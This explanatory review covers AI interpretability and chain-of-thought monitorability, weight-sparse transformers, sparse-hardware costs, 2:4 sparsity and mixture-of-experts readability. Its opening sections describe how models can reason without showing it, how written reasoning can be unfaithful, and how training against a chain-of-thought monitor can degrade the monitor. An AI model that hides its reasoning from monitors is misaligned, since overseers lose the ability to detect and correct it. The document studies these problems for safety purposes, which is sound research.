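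A bound of 11,662 steps is therefore not very reassuring on its own. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, who has put this kind of argument to experts in circuit complexity. They told him that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. The post also cites an estimate that open models needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks they could do without written reasoning. It says that this number is uncertain and that adding loops probably helps less than adding new layers.

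Dangerous behaviour may not need many steps. A model can choose to take a shortcut within a single forward pass, and nothing in its architecture forces that choice to appear in its chain of thought.

Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out or misstates what actually led to the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a readable token is a snapshot of a calculation, not an explanation of it. But there is decent evidence that this is less of a problem when a model needs its written reasoning to do the task. In two 2025 studies they cite, models that had to use their chain of thought to do well struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

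Training can make a chain of thought less readable without any change to the architecture. Korbak warns that heavy reinforcement learning may cause the chain of thought to drift from ordinary English, because it rewards correct answers rather than clear explanations. Models already use some words in odd ways. Trying to fix the problem through training can also backfire. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* cites work by Bowen Baker, Korbak's colleague at OpenAI, which suggests that rewarding a model for satisfying a chain-of-thought monitor makes the monitor less useful.

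### Proposals to report architecture changes

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took a position on this before the Astra dispute. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, all else being equal, until other ways of inspecting models are as informative. But all else is rarely equal, and *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* points out that if readable reasoning makes a model less efficient, no company wants to be the only one to accept the penalty. It suggests, among other things, that companies make voluntary commitments together while the penalty is still small.

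Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and that outside evaluators verify the figures. A company could avoid revealing its model's design by giving the depth as a multiple of an open model's. Companies would also test how easily their models can reason without showing that reasoning, let outside experts review the results, and publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

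Europe already has a partial requirement. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) says that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such a report with the AI Office.

People who want binding commitments disagree about whether to base them on architecture, monitorability tests or both. A contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that tests alone will make models look safer than they are. A company can also calculate a model's depth, an architectural measure, before training it. But depth and monitorability tests can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. By Pachocki's account, Astra's depth is less than twice GPT-4's, yet its monitorability fell substantially. DiffusionGemma may be up to 28.6 times as deep as the model it came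 from, but it did about as well in the monitorability tests.

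## Weight-sparse transformers and the price of readable circuits

A chain of thought lets people read what a model writes, but not the network that produces it. To make the network itself readable, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). The remaining connections often formed circuits small enough to draw on a page, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. This is the most direct evidence that computational requirements hold back an interpretable design, though it leaves open how much of the extra computation is due to the chips.

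### Superposition

A single neuron in an ordinary language model often responds to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the model must represent three concepts. The values of the two neurons define a point in a plane, and each concept can have its own direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the next layer reads 1 along the first direction and −0.5 along the others. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes these false readings. If two concepts are present together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works best when concepts rarely coincide. The drawback is that each neuron helps represent at least two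 concepts, so anyone looking at a single neuron sees a mixture.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how strong the mixing can be. They trained a small model whose neurons were easy to interpret, then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate one of that model's layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

Most interpretability research starts with a dense network and tries to untangle it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) instead describes training a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept across many neurons.

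### Training with almost no connections

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and learn from Python code. Each training step first updates every weight in the usual way, then keeps the entries furthest from zero in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Zeroed weights are updated too, so a connection removed at one step can return later if its new value is far enough from zero.

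Training starts with a dense model. The share of weights that are nonzero then falls linearly over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also allowed only a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be nonzero.

At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

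### Finding a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers attached an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, a single channel in an attention step, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. An optimiser then searched for switch settings that gave a low error with as few nodes left on as possible. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

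The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. The circuit was sufficient for the task, and it was also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers switched off only the circuit.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, an edge being one nonzero weight between two nodes. It works in two steps:

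- Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One responds to any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This supports their explanation better than the small circuit alone does, because they used it to predict a mistake that nobody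 had looked for.

Not every circuit was this clear. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day analysing each circuit by hand. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network. Those of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217.

### Why GPUs waste most of the work

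Appendix B of the OpenAI paper explains why these models run badly on GPUs. A GPU multiplies matrices by copying rectangular blocks of numbers into a processor's own memory and passing them to the tensor cores, which handle blocks of up to 128 by 256. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are scattered at random, such a block contains about 33 nonzero weights among 32,768. Almost no block is empty, so the chip can skip almost none. Even with 16-by-16 blocks, about 23 percent would contain at least one nonzero weight, so the chip would do about 23 percent of the work of a dense multiplication when only 0.1 percent is useful.

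The alternative is to multiply only the nonzero weights on the H100's ordinary arithmetic units, at about 60 trillion operations a second instead of the tensor cores' 989 trillion. If a dense multiplication takes W operations and a share s of the weights is nonzero, the sparse version is faster when

s × W / 60 < W / 989

or when s is below 60/989, about 6 percent. Gao and colleagues found that the real break-even point was below 1 percent. At 1 percent, the ordinary units would have to do useful work at about 10 trillion operations a second to match the tensor cores, a sixth of their own peak. Much of the difference probably goes on finding and fetching scattered numbers.

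The sparsest models are well past that point. With 0.1 percent of weights nonzero and the same efficiency, a sparse program would run about 10 times as fast as a dense one. At the ordinary units' full speed, it would run about 60 times as fast. Better software could therefore remove a good part of the waste in running these models on existing chips. The researchers didn't use such programs for training because they would have had to rebuild their code in a way that slowed down experiments.

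### Sparse weights when memory is the limit

The break-even calculation assumes that arithmetic limits the speed. When a model generates text for a few users at a time, the limit is how fast it can fetch weights from memory, and zeros can help by reducing the bytes to fetch. If half the weights are zero and one extra bit per weight marks which ones, each weight takes up 9 bits on average instead of 16.

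Even so, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight* that no earlier GPU program was faster than dense multiplication at about 50 percent zeros, because unpacking the weights took too long. Theirs is faster on an H100. Nvidia's tensor cores have a fast mode for matrices with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, and most of the nonzero weights fit that pattern even when they are scattered. The program moves about 18 percent into free slots in neighbouring groups and handles the last 1 percent or so separately. It is still slower than dense multiplication when the model reads a long prompt, because arithmetic is then the limit.

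Kim, Lee and Do (2026), in *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference*, also skip inputs that hardly matter for the current token. On two smaller GPUs with slower memory, their method averaged 1.88 and 2.11 times the speed of dense multiplication.

Hooker predicted that better chips or software would correct the bias against unstructured sparsity. That has thus come partly true, but for much denser models than interpretability needs. Developers usually make these models by deleting weights after training, which soon hurts quality. In tests that Lu and colleagues cite, the better of two deletion methods raised the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight Llama model from 5.47 to 6.88 at 50 percent zeros and to 68.8 at 70 percent. There is a commercial reason to speed up matrices that are half zeros, but hardly any to speed up matrices that are 99.9 percent zeros.

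### Costs that a faster chip would leave

Training also involves computation that sparse weights don't reduce. For each layer, a training step does three matrix multiplications of about equal size. One multiplies the weights by the inputs, and another uses the weights to pass the error signal back to the layer below. Both could skip the zero weights. The third multiplies the inputs by the error signals to calculate how each weight should change. Neither the inputs nor the error signals share the weights' pattern of zeros, and the result includes a number for every weight, zero or not. Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be only about three times as fast.

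In principle the program needs the third result only for weights that survive the next cut, but it has to calculate the changes to determine which ones those are. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights will survive, or waiting many steps between searches for new connections.

The optimiser, Adam, also stores two running averages for each weight, including the zeros. Keeping these averages for only the most important weights made the models learn noticeably worse. The gradual change from dense to sparse adds more computation, since an average of about 25 percent of the weights are nonzero over the whole run. Many neurons also "die" during training, which means they stop responding to any input and the computation on them is wasted. Most of these problems would remain on a chip that handled zeros perfectly, and solving them requires better training methods.

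Gao and colleagues don't say how much of the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from hardware and how much from optimisation. Multiplying by zeros could account for all of it, since in the sparsest models a dense program does 1,000 multiplications for each one that affects the result. But they don't say whether their estimate counts those wasted multiplications.

A comparison at an equal number of useful operations, like the one between LSTMs and transformers, would help. The closest evidence is that wider models predicted code better than narrower ones with the same number of nonzero weights. Nobody has shown at large scale that this trend holds all the way from a fully dense model. If it did, a sparse model would learn more per useful operation, and its disadvantage would come from the hardware and the training method.

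### Is the gap physical?

Gao and colleagues argue that it is "impossible" for weight-sparse models to multiply matrices as efficiently as dense ones, even on hardware designed for them. In a dense matrix unit, each number travels a short, fixed distance from one multiplier to the next. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered, and each may have to be multiplied by any of a layer's inputs, so the chip needs wiring that can bring any weight to any multiplier. That wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic circuits.

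The paper is probably right that a dense chip will always fit more multiplications into a square millimetre. But it doesn't estimate how many more, and a sparse model has far fewer multiplications to do. Even if flexible wiring made each multiplication take up five times as much chip area, a chip that skipped 99.9 percent of them would still process the same matrix much faster than a dense chip of the same size.

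The best evidence on the size of the penalty comes from Cerebras, a company that makes chips from whole silicon wafers. Its current chip has about 900,000 small cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the combined speed of that memory at 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times that of an H100's main memory. The chip's advertised peak, which assumes sparse matrices, is 125,000 trillion operations a second. By the roofline rule, it needs at most 6 operations per byte to reach that peak, compared with about 295 for the H100, so poor data reuse is much less of a problem on the Cerebras chip.

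This chip also doesn't wire everything to everything, as each core connects only to its four neighbours. Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, describe how a sparse multiplication can work on it. Each nonzero weight travels with its column number. Cores at the edge pass both to the row of cores that store the matching inputs. Each core in that row uses the column number as an address in its own memory, fetches the input, multiplies it by the weight, and adds the product to a running total. This local lookup replaces most of the long wires, though memory and routing still take up space on the chip, and sending column numbers takes time.

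A rough calculation suggests that this flexibility reduces performance per unit of area by a small factor. Gwennap, in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*, reports that Cerebras's previous chip performs 7,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second and falls short of leading GPUs per watt and per unit of area. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models on the Cerebras Wafer Scale* (2024) gives the wafer's area as about 46,000 square millimetres and its manufacturing process as 7-nanometre. The chip therefore performs about 0.16 trillion operations a second per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, from the same manufacturing generation, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 826 square millimetres, or about 0.38 trillion per square millimetre. The GPU's advantage is a little over twofold, which would be minor next to a factor of 100, and some of it comes from the wafer's large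 memory rather than its wiring.

### Measured speed on a chip built for zeros

Cerebras designed its chips to skip zeros wherever they fall. In *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues at Cerebras and Neural Magic, a company that made software for sparse models, report that the speedup on a 12,000-by-12,000 matrix came close to the theoretical limit, which is about 3.3 times at 70 percent zeros. They also used the chips to retrain a 7-billion-weight Llama model after setting some of its weights to zero. The model's average test score fell from 42.1 to 40.5 with 50 percent zeros and to 38.7 with 70 percent.

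Independent tests are less encouraging at the sparsity that readable circuits need. Shah and colleagues multiplied random sparse matrices and found the Cerebras system up to 100 times as fast as a server processor when 90 percent of the entries were zeros. Beyond 99 percent, its lead shrank or disappeared, because most cores had too few numbers to work on and moving data to and from the wafer took up much of the time. The test compares the wafer with an ordinary processor, so it isn't a fair test of the wiring argument, and keeping more data on the wafer between steps could avoid part of the delay. Still, nobody has yet demonstrated a chip that runs a 99.9 percent sparse model efficiently.

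Suitable hardware has also existed for some time without changing which models win. *SPDF* (2023) includes a graph from a 2021 talk showing measured speedups from scattered zeros on the previous Cerebras chip. Cerebras' *Introducing Sparse Llama* attributes the absence of sparsity from major language models mainly to lost accuracy and difficult training, and lists poor GPU support as a further obstacle. Cerebras sells chips for sparse models and so has a commercial incentive to blame GPUs first, which makes this fairly strong evidence that hardware was not the only barrier.

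### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit is useful for safety only if the full model uses it. In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the researcher found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use.

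One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after a sentence about a woman. No model would have learned this rule from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95 percent of the time. A sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, an optimiser can apparently build a new behaviour just by switching some of them off.

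Individual parts also changed function. In one full model, an attention head attended back to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence and got the right answer in a different way. One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.

The most worrying test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first. The researcher pruned a model 100 times, using only sentences in which the two had different genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, as they would if they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model got 81 percent of those sentences right, so someone who trusted such a circuit would have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly.

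The criticism is of pruning, not training with sparse weights. The researcher also set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had frozen them at their average values. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. Choosing a pronoun would then have taken about 100 nodes. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, because a failure predicted from it also occurred in the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest available test, which replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random other inputs.

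### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning. They remove a single weight, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short program describing those places. For one weight, the program only checks whether the current word is "import" or "from", two Python keywords.

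They then test the description on new text. Restoring the weight only at the positions where the program predicts it matters must recover at least 75 percent of the lost accuracy, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 25 percent. The program may pick out at most half of all positions, which rules out descriptions too broad to be informative. A weight counts as reliable only if it passes on average over ten separate samples, by a clear margin over chance.

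| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights that pass on the original text | Nonzero weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the February replication | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the same replication | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

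The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which doesn't match these results. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse model's weights pass about six times as often as the other model's. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret, without relying on the disputed pruning step.

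Most of the surviving weights still fail the test, even in the sparse models. Some may have a clear purpose that the short programs can't express, because the programs look at nearby words and not at meaning. When a weight passes, a reader learns only when it matters, not what it contributes to the calculation, which they would need to know to predict the effect of a change.

### Ways round the cost

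Even the people who developed the method don't mainly plan to train large sparse models from scratch. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, the paper's lead author, calls the expense "a terrible cost" and treats having to train new models as a downside he accepts to get clean circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, also reports that researchers still struggle to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

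Gao and colleagues offer a way to keep an existing, efficient dense model. They train a sparse model alongside it, with small translators connecting the two before each attention step and each block of neurons. They train the sparse model to match the dense model's internal values, and to give the same predictions when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. People can then study the sparse model and test what they learn on the dense one.

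In one experiment, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. Both models are small, with four layers, and the sparse model still has to reproduce everything the dense model does, so the researchers don't expect to explain a whole frontier model this way.

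They suggest training the sparse partner only on a narrow set of examples that matter for safety, such as cases of deception or refusal, which should need far less computation. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) offers some small-scale support. Models with 75 percent of their weights set to zero stayed accurate on a narrow family of tasks, but did worse after training on a broader one. As with the pronouns, the danger is that a circuit that explains deception in the chosen examples may explain little about deception in other cases, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

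Researchers can also look for sparse structure in a dense model after training. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, tries this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They replaced its neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units and calculated every direct connection between units, about 331 million "virtual weights" in total. Many were side effects of superposition. For example, after the letters "IN", the strongest direct connection favoured the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other connections normally cancel it out.

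Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15 percent of the 331 million connections is still about 50 million, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. The dense model keeps its speed on ordinary chips, but the people who have to make sense of it have more work to do.

Korznikov and colleagues make the activations sparse instead of the weights, which suits chips better. Each block of neurons in their five-layer model contains 8,192, but only the eight most active pass on a signal for any given token. The weights stay dense, so tensor cores can still do the large multiplication that determines which eight are most active. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether the neuron would respond to new text 87 percent of the time, compared with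 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

Making the model readable took about eight times as many neurons as the dense model had, far less than a factor of 100. The result comes from a tiny model trained on children's stories, and its neurons are still densely connected to one another. Each circuit explains a single prediction rather than a whole task, and the median circuit has 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues found the circuits by setting other neurons to zero, so the circuits need the same check for faithfulness as those in weight-sparse models.

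## Two kinds of sparsity that chips support

GPUs can hardly use the scattered zeros of a weight-sparse model, but they handle some other forms of sparsity much better. In 2020, Nvidia introduced circuits for 2:4 sparsity, which allows at most two nonzero values in every group of four. Nvidia has kept these circuits in every generation since, yet few developers use them. Mixtures of experts spread without dedicated circuits and now dominate among the largest models. Dedicated circuits are therefore not required for a method to spread, nor do they guarantee that it will. Mixtures of experts also make it possible to test whether a kind of sparsity that GPUs run efficiently makes a model easier to interpret.

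### How 2:4 sparsity works

For example, to fit the four neighbouring weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7 to the 2:4 pattern, a developer keeps the two furthest from zero, 0.9 and −0.7, and drops the others. The chip stores each kept value with a 2-bit number for its position in the group. When it multiplies, it uses those positions to select the first and fourth inputs and skips the other two, so the tensor cores can process a matrix up to twice as fast.

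The main alternative to dropping half of a model's weights is quantization, which keeps every weight but rounds it to fewer bits. Halving the number of bits also doubles the tensor cores' nominal speed.

### Dropping weights or rounding them

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) compared these options on two 8-billion-weight language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The study measured over 220,000 configurations and timed both methods on three generations of Nvidia GPU. It covered the numbers inside the attention step as well as the weights.

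Dropping half of the weights saves less memory than it seems to, because the chip has to store the positions too. If each kept value takes k bits, the cost is

bits per original weight = k/2 + 1

The k/2 term is there because half of the values remain, and the 1 comes from storing two 2-bit positions for every four weights. With 8-bit values, the total is 4 + 1 = 5 bits per weight, so a 2:4 matrix takes as much memory as a dense matrix of 5-bit weights. With 16-bit values, it takes 9 bits per weight, more than a dense 8-bit matrix.

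The table compares the two on random numbers from a bell curve, with each using equal or nearly equal resources. In most cases both also need a small shared scale factor, which the table leaves out.

| Bits per weight | 2:4 version | Error | Dense version | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 against 8 | 16-bit values | 36.4% | 8-bit | 0.6% |
| 5 | 8-bit values | 36.4% | 5-bit | 5.5% |
| 4 | 6-bit values | 36.4% | 4-bit | 11.7% |
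| 3 | 4-bit values | 37.3% | 3-bit | 27.4% |

Each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error but does nothing to reduce the error from weights that 2:4 sparsity has deleted. The ranking was the same on real models. 2:4 did worse than the alternative at every memory budget, and came closest at about 3 bits, where its error on one set of attention values was 5 percent higher.

The rigid pattern causes only part of the error. In random data like this, the two smallest of every four numbers account for 13.2 percent of the sum of squares. If the chip could drop the smallest half of all the numbers, wherever they were, the loss would be about 7 percent. That would lower the error from 36 to 27 percent, still far above the 5.5 percent error of dense 5-bit weights.

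Qin also made 108 comparisons between formats with the same advertised speed. 2:4 had the smaller error in six, all against weak versions of 8-bit or 4-bit rounding and never against FP8 or NVFP4, the stronger 8-bit and 4-bit formats. It also fell further short of its advertised speed. With 16-bit weights, it ran at 74 to 89 percent of dense FP8's speed, depending on the GPU.

### Where 2:4 still helps

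On an H100, a developer who has already reached 8 bits can't lower the precision further, because the chip's tensor cores have no 4-bit format suited to language models. Adding 2:4 sparsity is the only one of these steps left. Across the three GPUs, it made the main multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast once no lower precision was available. In a full serving test on an H100, an 8-bit Llama model with 2:4 weights processed prompts 27 percent faster than the dense 8-bit version, and generated answers 18 percent faster for a single user.

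The price is retraining. The table gives results for the 8-bit Llama model, with GSM8K scores from 250 school mathematics problems.

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| 2:4, no retraining | 17.82 | 2.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 30.8% |
| 2:4, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63.2% |

The two retrained models have almost the same perplexity, yet one solves half as many problems as the other. Anyone who checked only perplexity would have stopped retraining far too early. (They also learned from different text, so the length of retraining may not explain the whole gap. The test is too small to show that the better one really beats the dense model.)

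Blackwell's sparse 4-bit mode uses another pattern, which keeps two of the four neighbouring pairs in every eight weights. A model retrained for ordinary 2:4 would have to lose a third of its remaining weights to work in this mode, which ruins it. Qin retrained a model for the new pattern on 1 billion tokens, and it solved 13 percent of the problems, compared with 46 percent for the dense 4-bit model. Longer retraining might close that gap, but a developer would have to pay for retraining again.

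Meanwhile, software support for 2:4 sparsity is disappearing. Qin reports that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and LLM Compressor, a tool for shrinking them, removed it in 2026 because few users relied on it.

This is evidence against the idea that chip support alone would get sparse methods adopted. The market's leading GPUs had dedicated circuits for 2:4 for six years, and it still wasn't widely used. The same chips kept getting better at low-precision dense arithmetic, which gave developers a similar speedup with much less work. A sparse method has to beat whatever else a new chip offers, and Nvidia can add lower precision for all its customers at once. But the case is weaker evidence about models with 99.9 percent zeros, since 2:4 can't skip more than half of the weights.

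### Routing tokens to experts

In a mixture of experts, the experts take the place of some of a transformer's large blocks of neurons. For each token, the router, itself a small network, gives every expert a score. The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights, which typically add up to 1. It then runs only those experts and adds up their results:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_kE_k(x)

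Here x is the list of numbers representing the token, E₁ is the first chosen expert and g₁ is its weight. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or fewer than 2 percent.

Each expert is an ordinary block with full weight matrices. The chip sorts a batch of tokens by expert and multiplies each group by that expert's matrices, which is still dense matrix multiplication. The sparsity comes from skipping whole experts, so the chip doesn't have to search for individual zeros or load experts that no token in the batch needs.

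Mixtures of experts also learn more from each operation. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 10 billion tokens of science and source code. Their standard mixture of experts reached a loss of 2.22, against 2.45 for a dense model. The mixture did only 3.5 percent more computation per token but had 3.5 times as many weights. This more efficient learning is probably the main reason mixtures of experts spread and 2:4 sparsity didn't. 2:4 sparsity deletes weights that a trained model was using, whereas a mixture of experts adds weights and skips most of them for each token.

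The extra weights need memory. Even at 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100s can hold. The chips also need very large batches. A token uses one expert in 56, so for each expert to receive the 295 inputs that keep an H100 busy at 16 bits, the system needs about 16,500 tokens at once. A company with many users can gather that many, but someone running the model at home can't.

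Spreading the experts over many chips puts a heavy load on the network between them. Suppose a token's list holds 7,000 16-bit numbers, which take up 14 kilobytes. If the token's 16 experts sit on 16 other chips, the system sends out 224 kilobytes and gets as much back, for every token in every such layer. It also has to wait for the slowest chip to finish.

So mixtures of experts suit tensor cores well but memory and networks rather badly. Large AI companies accepted those drawbacks because the models were better for the same amount of computation. Nvidia added special circuitry for mixtures of experts in Rubin after they had become popular, whereas it added circuitry for 2:4 sparsity before that method was popular.

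### Are experts easier to read?

If a router sends each token to a few specialists, people might be able to learn what each specialist does. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (*The Expert Strikes Back*, 2026) tested this on 12 models. They chose 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of LaTeX notation, and trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from between 1 and 64 neurons. The concept probably has its own neuron if the classifier needs only one, and it is spread out if the classifier needs dozens.

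A single neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while dense models did much worse with only one. Total size doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for each token, did better than a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

The test somewhat favours mixtures of experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues took the best expert in the entire model, and a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 6,000 experts, while a dense model has only one block per layer to choose from. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

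They then tried to describe whole experts in OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, a language model read the 20 passages in which the expert had changed the layer's output most, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then used the label to try to distinguish ten new passages that activated the expert from ten that activated other experts. They scored the results with F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1.

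Most experts scored above 0.8. Qwen3 had the highest average, with many experts above 0.9, while ERNIE's scores were slightly lower and more variable. These scores are good but less impressive than they look, because answering "yes" to all 20 passages would score 0.67.

The labels were often very specific. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes rules from role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert handles the provinces and districts of Iran.

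Models with sparser routing had cleaner neurons and more reliable labels. Qwen3, which uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, or 6 percent, did best. Mixtral, which uses 25 percent, had the least clean neurons of the mixture models, but they were still cleaner than those of comparable dense models. If the trend continues, commercial pressure towards sparser routing is making models easier to interpret as a side effect. But these models differ in their training data and in many other ways, and none is as large or as sparse as K3.

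Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at Qwen3 in more detail in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's output into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, so they could calculate each expert's share of every feature. In each of the three layers they studied, 85 to 93 percent of about a million features depended mainly on one or two experts.

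Some experts had a clear subject. In one layer, 87 percent of the features sampled from expert 50 concerned Java programming, compared with 2 percent for the other experts. But another expert in the same layer covered both coding algorithms and physical fitness. Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model and warn that their autoencoder can split one feature into several or merge it into another.

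### From a label to an explanation

Knowing that an expert deals with Java doesn't tell us what it does to a particular line of Java. By the figures for that layer, an average expert is a main contributor to roughly 9,000 features, too many for a short label to cover. Experts also work together, and there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 of the 128 in each layer. The readable rules of XCON, DEC's expert system, posed a similar problem on a far smaller scale.

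Herbst and colleagues checked whether experts contribute to the outputs their labels suggest. For example, they measured how much one OLMoE expert helped predict "room" in the sentence "We need to address the elephant in the room". In tests of 30 experts, the labelled expert usually ranked among the top eight contributors in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out about 80 percent of the time. These results are evidence that the labels mean something, but the tests measure only an expert's direct contribution to a word. They don't show how the model arrived at the word or what would happen if someone removed the expert.

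Many developers also push routers to spread tokens evenly across experts, either by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training loss or by adjusting the router's scores. If one expert gets most of the tokens, its chip becomes a bottleneck while others sit idle, and the neglected experts learn little. But a router pushed to balance the load may split one subject between several experts, or give a rare subject to an expert that already has another. That could explain the expert on algorithms and fitness, though nobody has tested it. Zhuo and colleagues suggest using their method to compare ways of balancing the load. If balancing does make the experts' subjects less distinct, the need to keep every chip busy offsets some of the interpretability gained from sparse routing.

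### Designs meant to be readable

Cleaner neurons inside the experts don't guarantee a readable output, because every expert in a standard mixture writes to the same list of numbers and the layer adds their contributions together. Mankash and colleagues had a language model describe what each number in the output responds to, then tested the descriptions on new text. Their score corrects for descriptions vague enough to fit other numbers too, so 0 means a description works no better than one written for another number, and 1 is perfect.

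Their own design, Mixture of Wide Experts, keeps the experts' contributions separate. Each layer has 768 tiny experts, and the router picks 38 for each token. Every expert reads the token's whole list of numbers but can change only one number in the output.

| Model | Weights, millions | Loss | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 | 2.220 | 0.268 |
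| Mixture of Wide Experts | 274.2 | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture scored worse than the dense model, and no better than it did after a random rotation scrambled its output numbers. Routing alone therefore won't make every part of a model readable. This is consistent with the results of Herbst and colleagues, who studied neurons inside the experts and whole experts.

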